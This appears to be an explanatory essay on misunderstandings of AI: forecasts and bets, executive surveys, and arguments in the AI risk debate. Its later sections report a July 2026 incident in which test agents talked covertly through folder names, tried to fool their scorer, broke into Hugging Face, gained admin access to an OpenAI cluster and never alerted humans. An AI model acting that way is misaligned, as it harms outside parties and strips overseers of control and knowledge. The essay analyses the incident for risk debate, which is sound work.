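A programmer who had tried only GPT-3 would reasonably have said that language models can't program. One who tried Codex once on a hard problem might have agreed. On one problem in the Codex paper, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of working. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Programmers can then run tests to find an attempt that works.

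The opposite mistake is to assume that an impressive demonstration shows normal performance. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and Astra painted a remarkably good Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth attempt. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that roboticists were shocked but that the model is "currently" not very useful. Lin recommends testing the whole deployed system on realistic tasks, then repeating the tests with small changes to see whether the ability persists. Most people won't run such tests, but they can at least ask which system somebody used, when, and how many attempts it took.

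### The AI effect

People can also keep their opinion of AI steady by changing what they mean by intelligence, which researchers call the AI effect. Playing chess well and recognising speech once seemed to require intelligence, but many people reclassified them as mere computation after machines could do them. A well-known saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described the same pattern in *Machines Who Think*.

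People are sometimes right to change their test for intelligence after a machine passes it, because the test was flawed. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics objected, with some justification, that it won by examining enormous numbers of positions. People had taken chess as a sign of intelligence because humans who play it well tend to be good at other things too, but Deep Blue could only play chess. The match showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence.

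The excuse is weaker when people reuse it for each new ability without saying what would count as thinking. If they call every success "just computation" once they know how the machine did it, then "AI can think for itself" cannot become true whatever AI does. Calling an ability "just computation" is also a poor argument about its practical consequences, since a chess program that only calculates still wins games.

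Quiz writers can avoid most of these changes by asking about results. "AI can beat top chess players" has had the same answer since 1997, even as opinions have changed about whether chess takes intelligence.

### Do language models understand?

Ai2 marked "understands cause and effect" as false, as though the answer were as settled as the size of an electron. Lin distinguishes two senses of understanding. Functional understanding is the ability to use information appropriately across different tasks, and Lin thinks current models have a good deal of it within limited domains. Human understanding involves a body and experience, and Lin thinks the models lack it. Some experts deny that they have either kind.

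Those who say that models understand can start from how people judge understanding in each other. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions sets a problem the pupil hasn't seen. If the pupil solves it, explains the steps and later uses the same idea elsewhere, the teacher accepts that the pupil understands, without examining the pupil's brain.

By that standard, the recent evidence is strong. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't have been copied from the training data, since no proof existed. Anthropic's researchers also traced separate internal steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which look more like combining two facts than reciting a sentence. Evidence from robots doesn't depend on fluent language. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, which folded T-shirts with an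 industrial robot that its developers had no folding data for. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as well as experienced human operators on their first try with that robot. GEN-1.5 can join two demonstrations into one longer action, such as unzipping a case and then taking out the money.

Sceptics reply that nobody knows how new these problems are. When π0.7 put a sweet potato into an air fryer, its developers presented this as a new combination of old skills. They had found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some data from a different robot arm. But The Decoder watched the video of that other arm and saw it open an air fryer and put a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. Even with that training data, π0.7 failed until a person talked it through the steps. The developers concede that with so much training data, they can hardly be certain which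 tasks are new. The same doubt applies to any language model trained on much of the internet.

AI systems sometimes succeed at a hard task and fail at easier ones it seems to depend on. This is another reason to doubt that they understand what they are doing, since a person who understands a difficult idea can usually handle the easy ones behind it. Some philosophers think no performance could settle whether a machine understands. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person follows the rules and gives perfect written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program also manipulates symbols without understanding them.

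The doubt about novelty is serious for robots and everyday questions but weak for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The argument that AI lacks a body is also getting weaker, because models like GEN-1.5 learn from cameras and from sensors in a robot's joints. AI still doesn't meet some of Lin's other conditions for human-like understanding, such as continuing to learn during use. Searle argued that even perfect answers would prove nothing about understanding, so AI's successes and failures are not evidence for or against his argument.

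The claim "AI understands nothing" is wrong if it means that models cannot apply ideas to new problems. It may well be right if it means that they lack the kind of understanding that comes with experience, but quiz writers should not score that version as right or wrong.

### Goals and forecasts

Some of the disagreement about goals disappears when people say whose goals they mean. Developers choose a training objective, and users give an agent a task. Experts disagree about whether a trained model also has aims of its own that persist across conversations. It is hard to describe the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without saying the agents were trying to achieve something. But the same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in the next, depending on the prompt, so any aims may belong to the role the prompt sets up and end with it. Lin uses words like "intention"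 functionally, which settles how to describe the behaviour but leaves open how stable it is.

Forecasts of when AI will match people can't be checked yet, and disagreement about them extends well beyond company executives. In robotics, Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could "totally" come to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Lee compares the robot model RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, with GPT-3 in 2020. Language models took five years to get from GPT-3 to capable coding agents, and the same interval from RT-2 would end in 2028. But this estimate extrapolates from a single case, and robots can break things when they make mistakes.

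Forecasters may also mean different things by "match people". Across the cities studied, Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers, but in Austin they crash slightly more often. There is no comparable figure for snow. Two experts could agree on these facts and still give different years for when AI learned to drive.

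## Do technology executives understand AI better than the public?

No published survey seems to have given technology executives the kind of AI quiz that the public has taken. However, executives and their critics have publicly accused each other of not understanding AI, and most of these disputes are old enough to compare with what happened next. Several surveys have also covered business leaders in general.

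An executive can be wrong about AI in at least four ways. Some misunderstand how it works, for instance by thinking of a language model as a program that somebody wrote line by line. Others misjudge what it can do now and lay off staff it can't replace. An executive can also predict correctly what AI will do but be wrong by years about when, or may be unable to tell whether an AI's answer is any good. Training in computer science protects people from the first error but much less from the other three.

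### Musk, Zuckerberg and Pinker

In July 2017, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for regulation. When a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about this during an online Q&A, he called such talk "pretty irresponsible" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). Two days later, Musk tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited".

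Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg offered much of an argument. Musk told a meeting of US governors that he had "exposure to the very cutting edge AI", according to Inquirer's *Mark Zuckerberg shuts down AI naysayers* (2017), but his listeners could not check what he had seen. When a Twitter user asked him to set out his case in a blog post, he answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon, according to Samuelson's *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Zuckerberg said that people need to be careful about what they build, which Musk could have accepted.

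The best-known AI systems of 2017 each did one thing, such as playing Go, so both men were making forecasts about systems that did not exist yet. Their forecasts do not show whether either man knew how a neural network works.

Axios (2017) reported Zuckerberg's prediction that AI would bring "so many improvements in the quality of our lives" within five to ten years. The ten years end in July 2027, and he already has a reasonable case, since driverless taxis have fewer crashes than human drivers in most of the places where researchers have compared them. Musk's warning that AI is the greatest risk to civilization also looks more plausible than it did, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond the task they had been given, although one break-in doesn't prove him right. The two men could both be right, because a technology can improve most people's lives for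 a decade and still be dangerous. Zuckerberg has also come to share Musk's view of how capable AI might become. In July 2025, he announced huge data centres for work on "superintelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Chatbots Are Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries*.

Musk made the stronger argument in his next dispute, with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In February 2018, Pinker said on a podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars, which Pinker called the first kind of advanced AI that people would see. Musk replied that Pinker had missed the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI, which would have a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". A utility function scores possible outcomes, and the system chooses actions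 that should lead to a high score. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments*, sided with Musk and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly".

The distinction between narrow and general AI was standard in the field, and Pinker's remark ignored it. But Musk's description of general AI doesn't fit today's most general systems, which grew out of text prediction and were never given an open-ended utility function. The distinction has also become less clear, since only four years later Gato could chat and stack blocks with the same weights.

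A better argument, close to Pinker's, is that engineers who want to sell cars have to make them safe, because a car that drives into pedestrians is a failed product. This argument works for driving because everybody knows what a crash is, but it works less well for a general agent, because its developers can't list in advance everything it should not do.

### "No idea what he is talking about"

In May 2020, after CNBC reported that several unnamed AI researchers disapproved of Elon Musk's comments about AI, Facebook's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, wrote on Twitter that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about". Musk replied "Facebook sucks", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*.

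Pesenti explained himself in a second tweet, which The Next Web reproduced. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, a meaningless concept. He also objected to the claim that it was "gonna be upon us very quickly" and thought Musk's talk of machines taking over distracted people from real problems such as fairness.

Experts still disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, set up Facebook's laboratory to create human-like intelligence, a goal close to AGI (Fortune, 2020). In December 2025, however, he dismissed general intelligence as an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed, and Musk wrote "Demis is right", as reported in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. Since leading researchers are on both sides,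 taking either side can't be a sign of ignorance.

Musk was closer to right about speed. OpenAI published GPT-3 about two weeks after Pesenti's tweets and released ChatGPT in 2022. "Very quickly" is too vague to be proved right or wrong, but someone who believed Musk in 2020 would have been less surprised by the next six years than someone who believed Pesenti.

Pesenti was right that unfair AI systems were already doing harm. Expertise in neural networks doesn't help much in judging whether talk of larger dangers draws attention away from that harm, because that is a question about politics and the press. Nor does it help much with two other criticisms that The Next Web lists. LeCun called Musk "nuts" for wanting regulation, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that Musk failed to see that AI would make people smarter.

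### The $500,000 bet

Musk has a worse record when he gives dates. In 2022, he said that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, offered to bet $100,000 against it. The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and other experts raised the total to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Musk did not take the bet, but its terms are still a useful test of both sides.

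Marcus drew up five tasks with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. To count as AGI, AI would have to manage at least three.

| Task | Wording that matters | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives | "accurately" | Probably met for many films |
| Read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | "reliably" | Probably met for most novels |
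| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | "any old random kitchen" | Not met |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code from a plain description, without just joining existing libraries | "reliably", "bug-free" | Met for length, not for freedom from bugs |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | "arbitrary" | Met for many hard proofs, not shown for all |

In early 2024, Google showed a Gemini model answering questions about a 44-minute silent comedy by Buster Keaton. This is weak evidence that it understood the film, because the film is famous and the model's training data probably contained summaries of it. Models have improved a lot since then, but a fair test would still need a film that nobody has written about and judges who agree on what counts as accurate.

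Current models can take in a whole novel at once and discuss why a character lied. Some can recite long passages from famous novels, so the judges would need to test models on new or unpublished books.

Robots are still far from being able to cook. π0.7 needed coaching just to use an air fryer, and a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen also has to find the pans.

AI agents now write programs much longer than 10,000 lines. Few programs of that length are free of bugs, whoever writes them, so most professional programmers don't meet this condition.

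In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checkable versions of several major new proofs, one of them within a day of finding the proof. Doing this for arbitrary proofs is a stricter standard, because some older proofs leave out steps or depend on results that nobody has yet put into checkable form.

A lenient judge would give Musk four of the five tasks, three years early, while a strict one might give him none. A judge in between would probably accept the films, novels and proofs, which are the three he needs to win. It would be odd to conclude that AI now has the flexibility of human intelligence when it can't cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, but that is a fault in the "three out of five" rule that Marcus and Wadhwa chose.

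Their article was mostly accurate about the AI of 2022. They said that AI made bizarre errors that nobody could reliably fix, and that the self-driving taxis Musk had promised had not arrived. They were less accurate about which tasks would be hard for AI. Marcus had originally written the tasks as things AI would be unable to do in 2029, and arranged them from the easiest for most humans to those that need the most expertise (The Next Web (2022)). AI's progress has not followed that order. It has done very well on the last task, the proofs, and worst on cooking, which is in the middle.

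Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has since accepted a bet with Marcus. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, some of them harder than those of 2022. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage risks ten dollars for each one he could win, so the bet is worthwhile for him only if he thinks AI has at least about a 91% chance of succeeding. In a 2026 comment quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The ten include the task about proofs, so his claim is true only on a very strict reading of "arbitrary".

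Musk made a bolder forecast in 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and Musk again did not accept. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus pointed out that if AI has to match any human at any intellectual work, a single counterexample refutes the forecast. There were still plenty of counterexamples at the end of 2025, so Musk was wrong. AI's astonishing results in mathematics over the following year don't change that, because he had given a date.

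### "It's not alive"

Few of these disputes were about how AI works. The main exception is an argument by Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the first popular web browser and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it credits a thing with a property that such things cannot have. The argument goes roughly like this:

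1. Animals and people have a drive to survive because evolution gave it to them.
2. AI did not evolve. It consists of mathematics, code and computers, which people build, own and control.
3. AI therefore has no wants or goals, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

The first step is sound. Intelligence does not automatically give a machine an animal's urge to stay alive or to dominate others. Anyone who fears, as many people do, that AI will have such an urge has to explain where it would come from.

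The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can pursue a goal without being alive or conscious, as a chess program pursues checkmate. The second step also contains two mistakes. Andreessen calls AI "a computer program like any other", although nobody writes a model's weights. He also takes for granted that people control AI, when the dispute is about whether they will keep that control. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a blog post from another technology investor, Point Nine, nominated the "not alive" sentence for a prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words.

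The critic Alan Jacobs noticed an inconsistency while annotating Andreessen's essay. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he says AI is only code and can't want anything. If Andreessen means that the tutor would merely behave compassionately, then an AI system could also behave destructively without any hatred, so his comparison of AI to a toaster isn't reassuring.

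In an interview that same month, Andreessen described AI as a "technical development" that responds to prompts (Fortune, 2023). That fairly described how most people used AI in 2023. An AI agent today may take hundreds of steps after a single prompt, and people may not look at most of them.

In his essay, Andreessen also asks for a testable hypothesis and a way to know when AI is getting dangerous. This is reasonable, and many people who warned about AI in 2023 answered it poorly. They could have named a warning sign in advance, such as agents attacking computers unrelated to their task. By that test, the agents' attack on a company in July 2026 was a warning. Andreessen could still maintain that the agents wanted nothing, but the company was attacked either way.

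### Travis Kalanick and "vibe physics"

In July 2025, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick told the *All-In* podcast that he had been exploring the edge of quantum physics with ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. He called this "vibe physics", after "vibe coding", in which people program by telling an AI system what they want. He said he had come "pretty damn close to some interesting breakthroughs". Futurism and Gizmodo both quote the remarks.

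Gizmodo's longer account includes qualifications that make Kalanick sound less foolish. He called himself an amateur, said that Grok made many mistakes, and warned that "you have to double and triple check". He also said that Grok could not come up with a new idea itself and that getting it to leave conventional wisdom was like pulling a donkey.

Kalanick overestimated his ability to check the chatbot's work. Suppose a chatbot's derivation contains ten errors and the user can recognise six of them. After an evening of corrections, the derivation looks flawless to the user because the four remaining errors are ones they can't see, and each correction has added to their feeling of making progress. Checking it again doesn't help if the same person does it. A physicist might find the other four errors in minutes. An experiment could show that the idea is wrong even if the mathematics is right,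 but Kalanick described no result that anyone else could test.

Gizmodo's explanation of why Kalanick was wrong has turned out to be less accurate than some of his own claims. It stated that language models can't reach new ways of thinking because they just put words together in the statistically most likely way. This is the "just autocomplete" error, and the claim was already doubtful at the time, since Google had announced AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics two months earlier. Kalanick had suggested that a later model might make breakthroughs, and he was right about mathematics, where the Riemann hypothesis was resolved sixteen months after the podcast.

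One of the hosts, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, predicted that models would learn from synthetic (computer-generated) data instead of depending on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero had already done this for Go, where the rules determine who has won. It also works for mathematics when a computer can check the answer. Physics is harder because a theory has to match observations as well as be internally consistent. According to Gizmodo, the hosts later distanced themselves from Kalanick's claims and joked about a "health check".

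### What executives and their staff report

Most executives covered by surveys work outside the technology industry. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours. American executives averaged 1.7 hours. About 3,000 American employees answered similar questions and averaged 1.8 hours, so executives had no more practical experience of AI than other workers.

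About nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Both executives and employees expected larger effects over the next three years, but they disagreed about how AI would affect employment.

| Expected effect of AI on their own firm over three years | Executives, four countries | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
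| Productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Number of employees | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |

Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists behind the survey, suggests that either employees know best and their bosses have fallen for the hype, or employees don't see the full picture. He suspects that the executives are "probably more correct" (Zillman, 2026, *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*). He gave the example of an executive who, after hearing employees discuss how AI could make their work more efficient, wondered whether to get rid of them.

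That example shows why executives might forecast job cuts well without understanding AI. They make the cuts, so their forecast partly reflects their plans. Making the cuts gives them no special insight into whether AI will be able to do the work afterwards. Their record on ordinary business forecasts is decent but not outstanding. In data from Yotzov and colleagues, firms that expected 10 percentage points more sales growth than others later had about 5 points more.

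Executives also report saving much more time with AI than non-managers do. Section, an AI consulting firm, surveyed 5,000 white-collar workers. Among executives, 33% said that AI saved them four to eight hours a week, 24% said eight to twelve, and 19% said more than twelve (Solis, 2026). Among non-managers, 40% said it saved them no time, and only 2% said it saved them more than twelve hours (People Matters). Most executives were excited about AI, while most non-managers were anxious (CHRO Association, *The AI Efficiency Puzzle*).

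The gap is smaller among people who use AI often. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people by the consulting firm BCG, found that among regular users, 60% of leaders and 42% of frontline office workers said they saved at least a working day each week. Of all respondents, 52% had only a limited understanding of what AI agents are.

These savings are hard to reconcile with the first survey. If executives typically use AI for an hour or two a week, few can be saving more than twelve hours with it. The samples differ, and some people in every survey give careless answers. Yotzov and colleagues had an advantage here because they used established business panels, several run by central banks, whose recruiters confirm each person's job.

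Some of the difference between executives and staff may be real. A chief executive who spends the day reading reports and writing messages does work that suits a language model, while a nurse or a warehouse supervisor may do little of it. The executive's mistake is to assume that everyone else saves as much time. Executives may also misjudge the gains themselves. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, and according to a summary by Rework, perceived productivity gains exceeded measured ones. The proposed explanation is that revenue takes time to arrive. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if people had simply overestimated the gains.

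However, not all executives are overly optimistic about AI. When the accounting firm PwC asked 4,454 chief executives about AI's effects in 2026, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs, and only 12% reported both, according to People Matters.

### Staffing decisions that companies reversed

A company that replaces staff with AI is betting on what AI can do now, and it usually finds out quickly whether it was right. In 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna had wrongly assumed that because AI could answer most customers, it could look after all of them. The company started recruiting people again but kept the assistant, which still handled a large share of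 enquiries.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an automated voice system for customer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls, while the employees' union said calls were rising. In August, the bank apologised and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. Managers could have learned this beforehand from their own call records, without knowing anything about neural networks.

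Two reversals can't show how often such decisions fail. Journalists are more likely to report an embarrassing reversal than a replacement that works, and a company that rehires a few people may never announce it. Both decisions also involved the AI of 2024 and 2025, and the same decisions might succeed with better systems.

### Incentives, distance and confidence

Financial interest is the most obvious explanation for executives' errors. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Wadhwa and Marcus suggested that Musk's forecasts distracted from the problems with Tesla's self-driving software. The dates Musk predicts also tend to be too early, as one would expect from somebody who gains when investors are excited, but a natural optimist would make the same errors.

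Technology executives have differing incentives. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, called his rivals' fascination with AGI "very religious". Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, notes that Mensch also wanted light regulation, which is easier to argue for if AI isn't about to outsmart humans. Critics have interests too. Pesenti worked for one of Musk's AI competitors, and Marcus has written books about what is wrong with AI. Andreessen himself says that people whose salaries depend on fear of AI are probably opportunists, but the same reasoning would apply to people who profit from enthusiasm about AI, as he does. Someone's interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

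Executives' distance from the work explains the staffing reversals better than it explains the disputes. Executives use AI for about as long each week as their employees do, but they don't take calls from customers whom the chatbot has repeatedly failed. The heads of AI companies may also be distant from the public. Harrison Dupré's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* describes their surprise at opinion polls in which most Americans say that AI is moving too fast. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, found the public's adoption of AI "surprisingly slow". Someone can misunderstand people in this way while knowing exactly how a model works.

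Success in another field may also make people too confident. Kalanick is the best example, since building Uber did not prepare him to spot errors in quantum mechanics. But he called himself an amateur, and many people who have never run a company have also believed that a chatbot helped them make a great discovery. Nobody has tested whether executives are more prone to this belief than other people with the same education.

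A few famous cases can't show whether technology executives understand AI better than the public. If three of five randomly chosen executives had made serious errors about AI, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of all executives who had done so would run from about 15% to 95%. The people in these disputes also weren't chosen at random. They became examples because they are famous, speak often and said something an expert objected to.

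"Technology executive" is also a broad category. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for work with AI, while Andreessen's expertise is in web browsers and investment. Hassabis would probably understand how AI works much better than the public, and a typical finance director would probably understand it about as well as other graduates. But understanding how AI works is not strong evidence that someone's forecasts are reliable. Pesenti knew far more about neural networks than Musk did, but was less accurate about how fast they would improve.

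## How does misunderstanding affect the debate about AI risk?

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk often attribute the other side's view to a misunderstanding of AI. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argued that such fears confuse intelligence with a drive for power. He also found it odd that people could imagine an AI that was able to run the world but couldn't understand what its makers meant.

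Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell blame misunderstanding for complacency about AI risk. Yudkowsky warned that people conclude too early that they understand AI. Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine can be dangerous without emotions or ambition if it pursues a badly chosen goal very competently.

Both explanations can be true of different people, and neither shows whether AI is dangerous. Someone can fear AI for a bad reason even when a good one exists. Examining the particular beliefs that confuse the debate is more useful, and an incident in July 2026 provides evidence about most of them.

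### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. By accident, an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into using the intended flaw.

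The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They report that the agents could install software from a shared store called Artifactory. An agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas. Other agents replied through folder names too. About 1,200 agents went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

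Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how the scoring worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flag, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the one it had calculated.

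The table combines the METR account with the company's own, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashes Artifactory; staff rebuild it, which wipes the messages, and restart the tests |
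| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; an alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
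| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, examined little beyond the week of 7–13 July, and agreed that the company could remove confidential information from their report. They could not question the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents. The transcripts were too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though it had run the other 5% of the agents. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their findings about motives.

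### "It would have to be conscious or evil"

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation of AI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that some people think an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. The reply is that a system only has to work out correctly that the strategy its developers intended isn't the best way to achieve its goal. Marc Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster overlooks the same possibility.

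The July agents fit this reply well. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 cited access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason for joining. None of this required hatred or any conscious experience, and 21 of the 100 even mentioned helping their peers or the group.

The incident also weakens Pinker's point about a brilliant machine that misunderstands its makers, because it shows that a system can represent what people want and still do something else. The agents' written reasoning often described their instructions accurately. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agent that called the attack "outside intended scope" continued anyway, and said it did so because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

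Pinker's defenders reasonably reply that a machine seeking a better test score has little reason to conquer anyone. The agents broke into a company to look for the equivalent of a marking scheme. A few held back, including one that refused to join because the attack was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, and they did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The incident shows that harm doesn't require malice, but not how large the harm could become.

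### "It only does what it was programmed to do"

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that lawmakers were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. This should be less surprising to anyone who knows that AI systems are "grown, not built".

Nobody at OpenAI programmed the message board either. The company trains some agents to work together using an approved tool, and believes this habit spread to agents without it. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding system became more common during the run, and training then reinforced them.

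A sceptic can reply that the hacking is unsurprising because OpenAI told these agents to hack and deliberately lowered their safeguards. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. This distinction is useful because a better sandbox would have prevented the attack. But the instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw in one particular program, so they explain why the agents were hacking but not why they attacked a different target.

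Another reply is that "nobody programmed it" can sound like "nobody is responsible", which doesn't follow, because people at OpenAI chose the rewards, the impossible tasks and the shared software store. OpenAI (2026) states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If so, customers were in less danger than readers of the story might think, but a model can also cause harm while a company is training and testing it, before it has any customers.

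### "We can always switch it off"

Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though it has no fear of death.

The July agents volunteered for risky experiments even when a failure would end their own chances, but this fits Russell's logic better than it first seems to. The experiments were part of their cheating research, and one involved crashing a target program to see what would replace it. One message told an agent to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and the agent accepted. However, many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the calculated flag. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one wrote before it agreed. By Russell's logic, an agent has no reason to avoid being stopped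 if it has nothing left to gain from running.

OpenAI had a working off switch, but it took eleven days from the first messages on the new boards to start using it, because the people who could have done so did not know what was happening. The agents did not tell them. Among roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Staff had wiped the earlier messages during the rebuild without understanding their importance, and agents were communicating again within a day of the restart.

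Better monitoring would shorten the delay, and OpenAI says it is spending much more on it. The switch is most reliable when the model runs only in its developer's data centre. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't switch off other people's copies. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines, and that kind of access could interfere with a shutdown. The belief that we can usually switch a model off if we notice in time is defensible, but less comforting.

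### "The board would stop it"

One British parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would step in: "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests responding by asking whether boards always prevent harm. That response is weak because no safeguard works every time, and people still rely on the boards of banks and airlines, alongside regulators.

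A company's board of directors can only stop what it hears about. One OpenAI team had seen message board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. When OpenAI first disclosed its role, it said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review (OpenAI, 2026), but the attack was already over.

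A board may also have less power than it appears to. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not accused him of building a dangerous system, so the episode shows only that a board's decision to dismiss a chief executive may be reversed.

Companies do sometimes stop. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. The parliamentarian's belief is reasonable for harms that become visible early and that people can repair, but it is much less reassuring about an accident that can't be undone.

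### "It's just hype"

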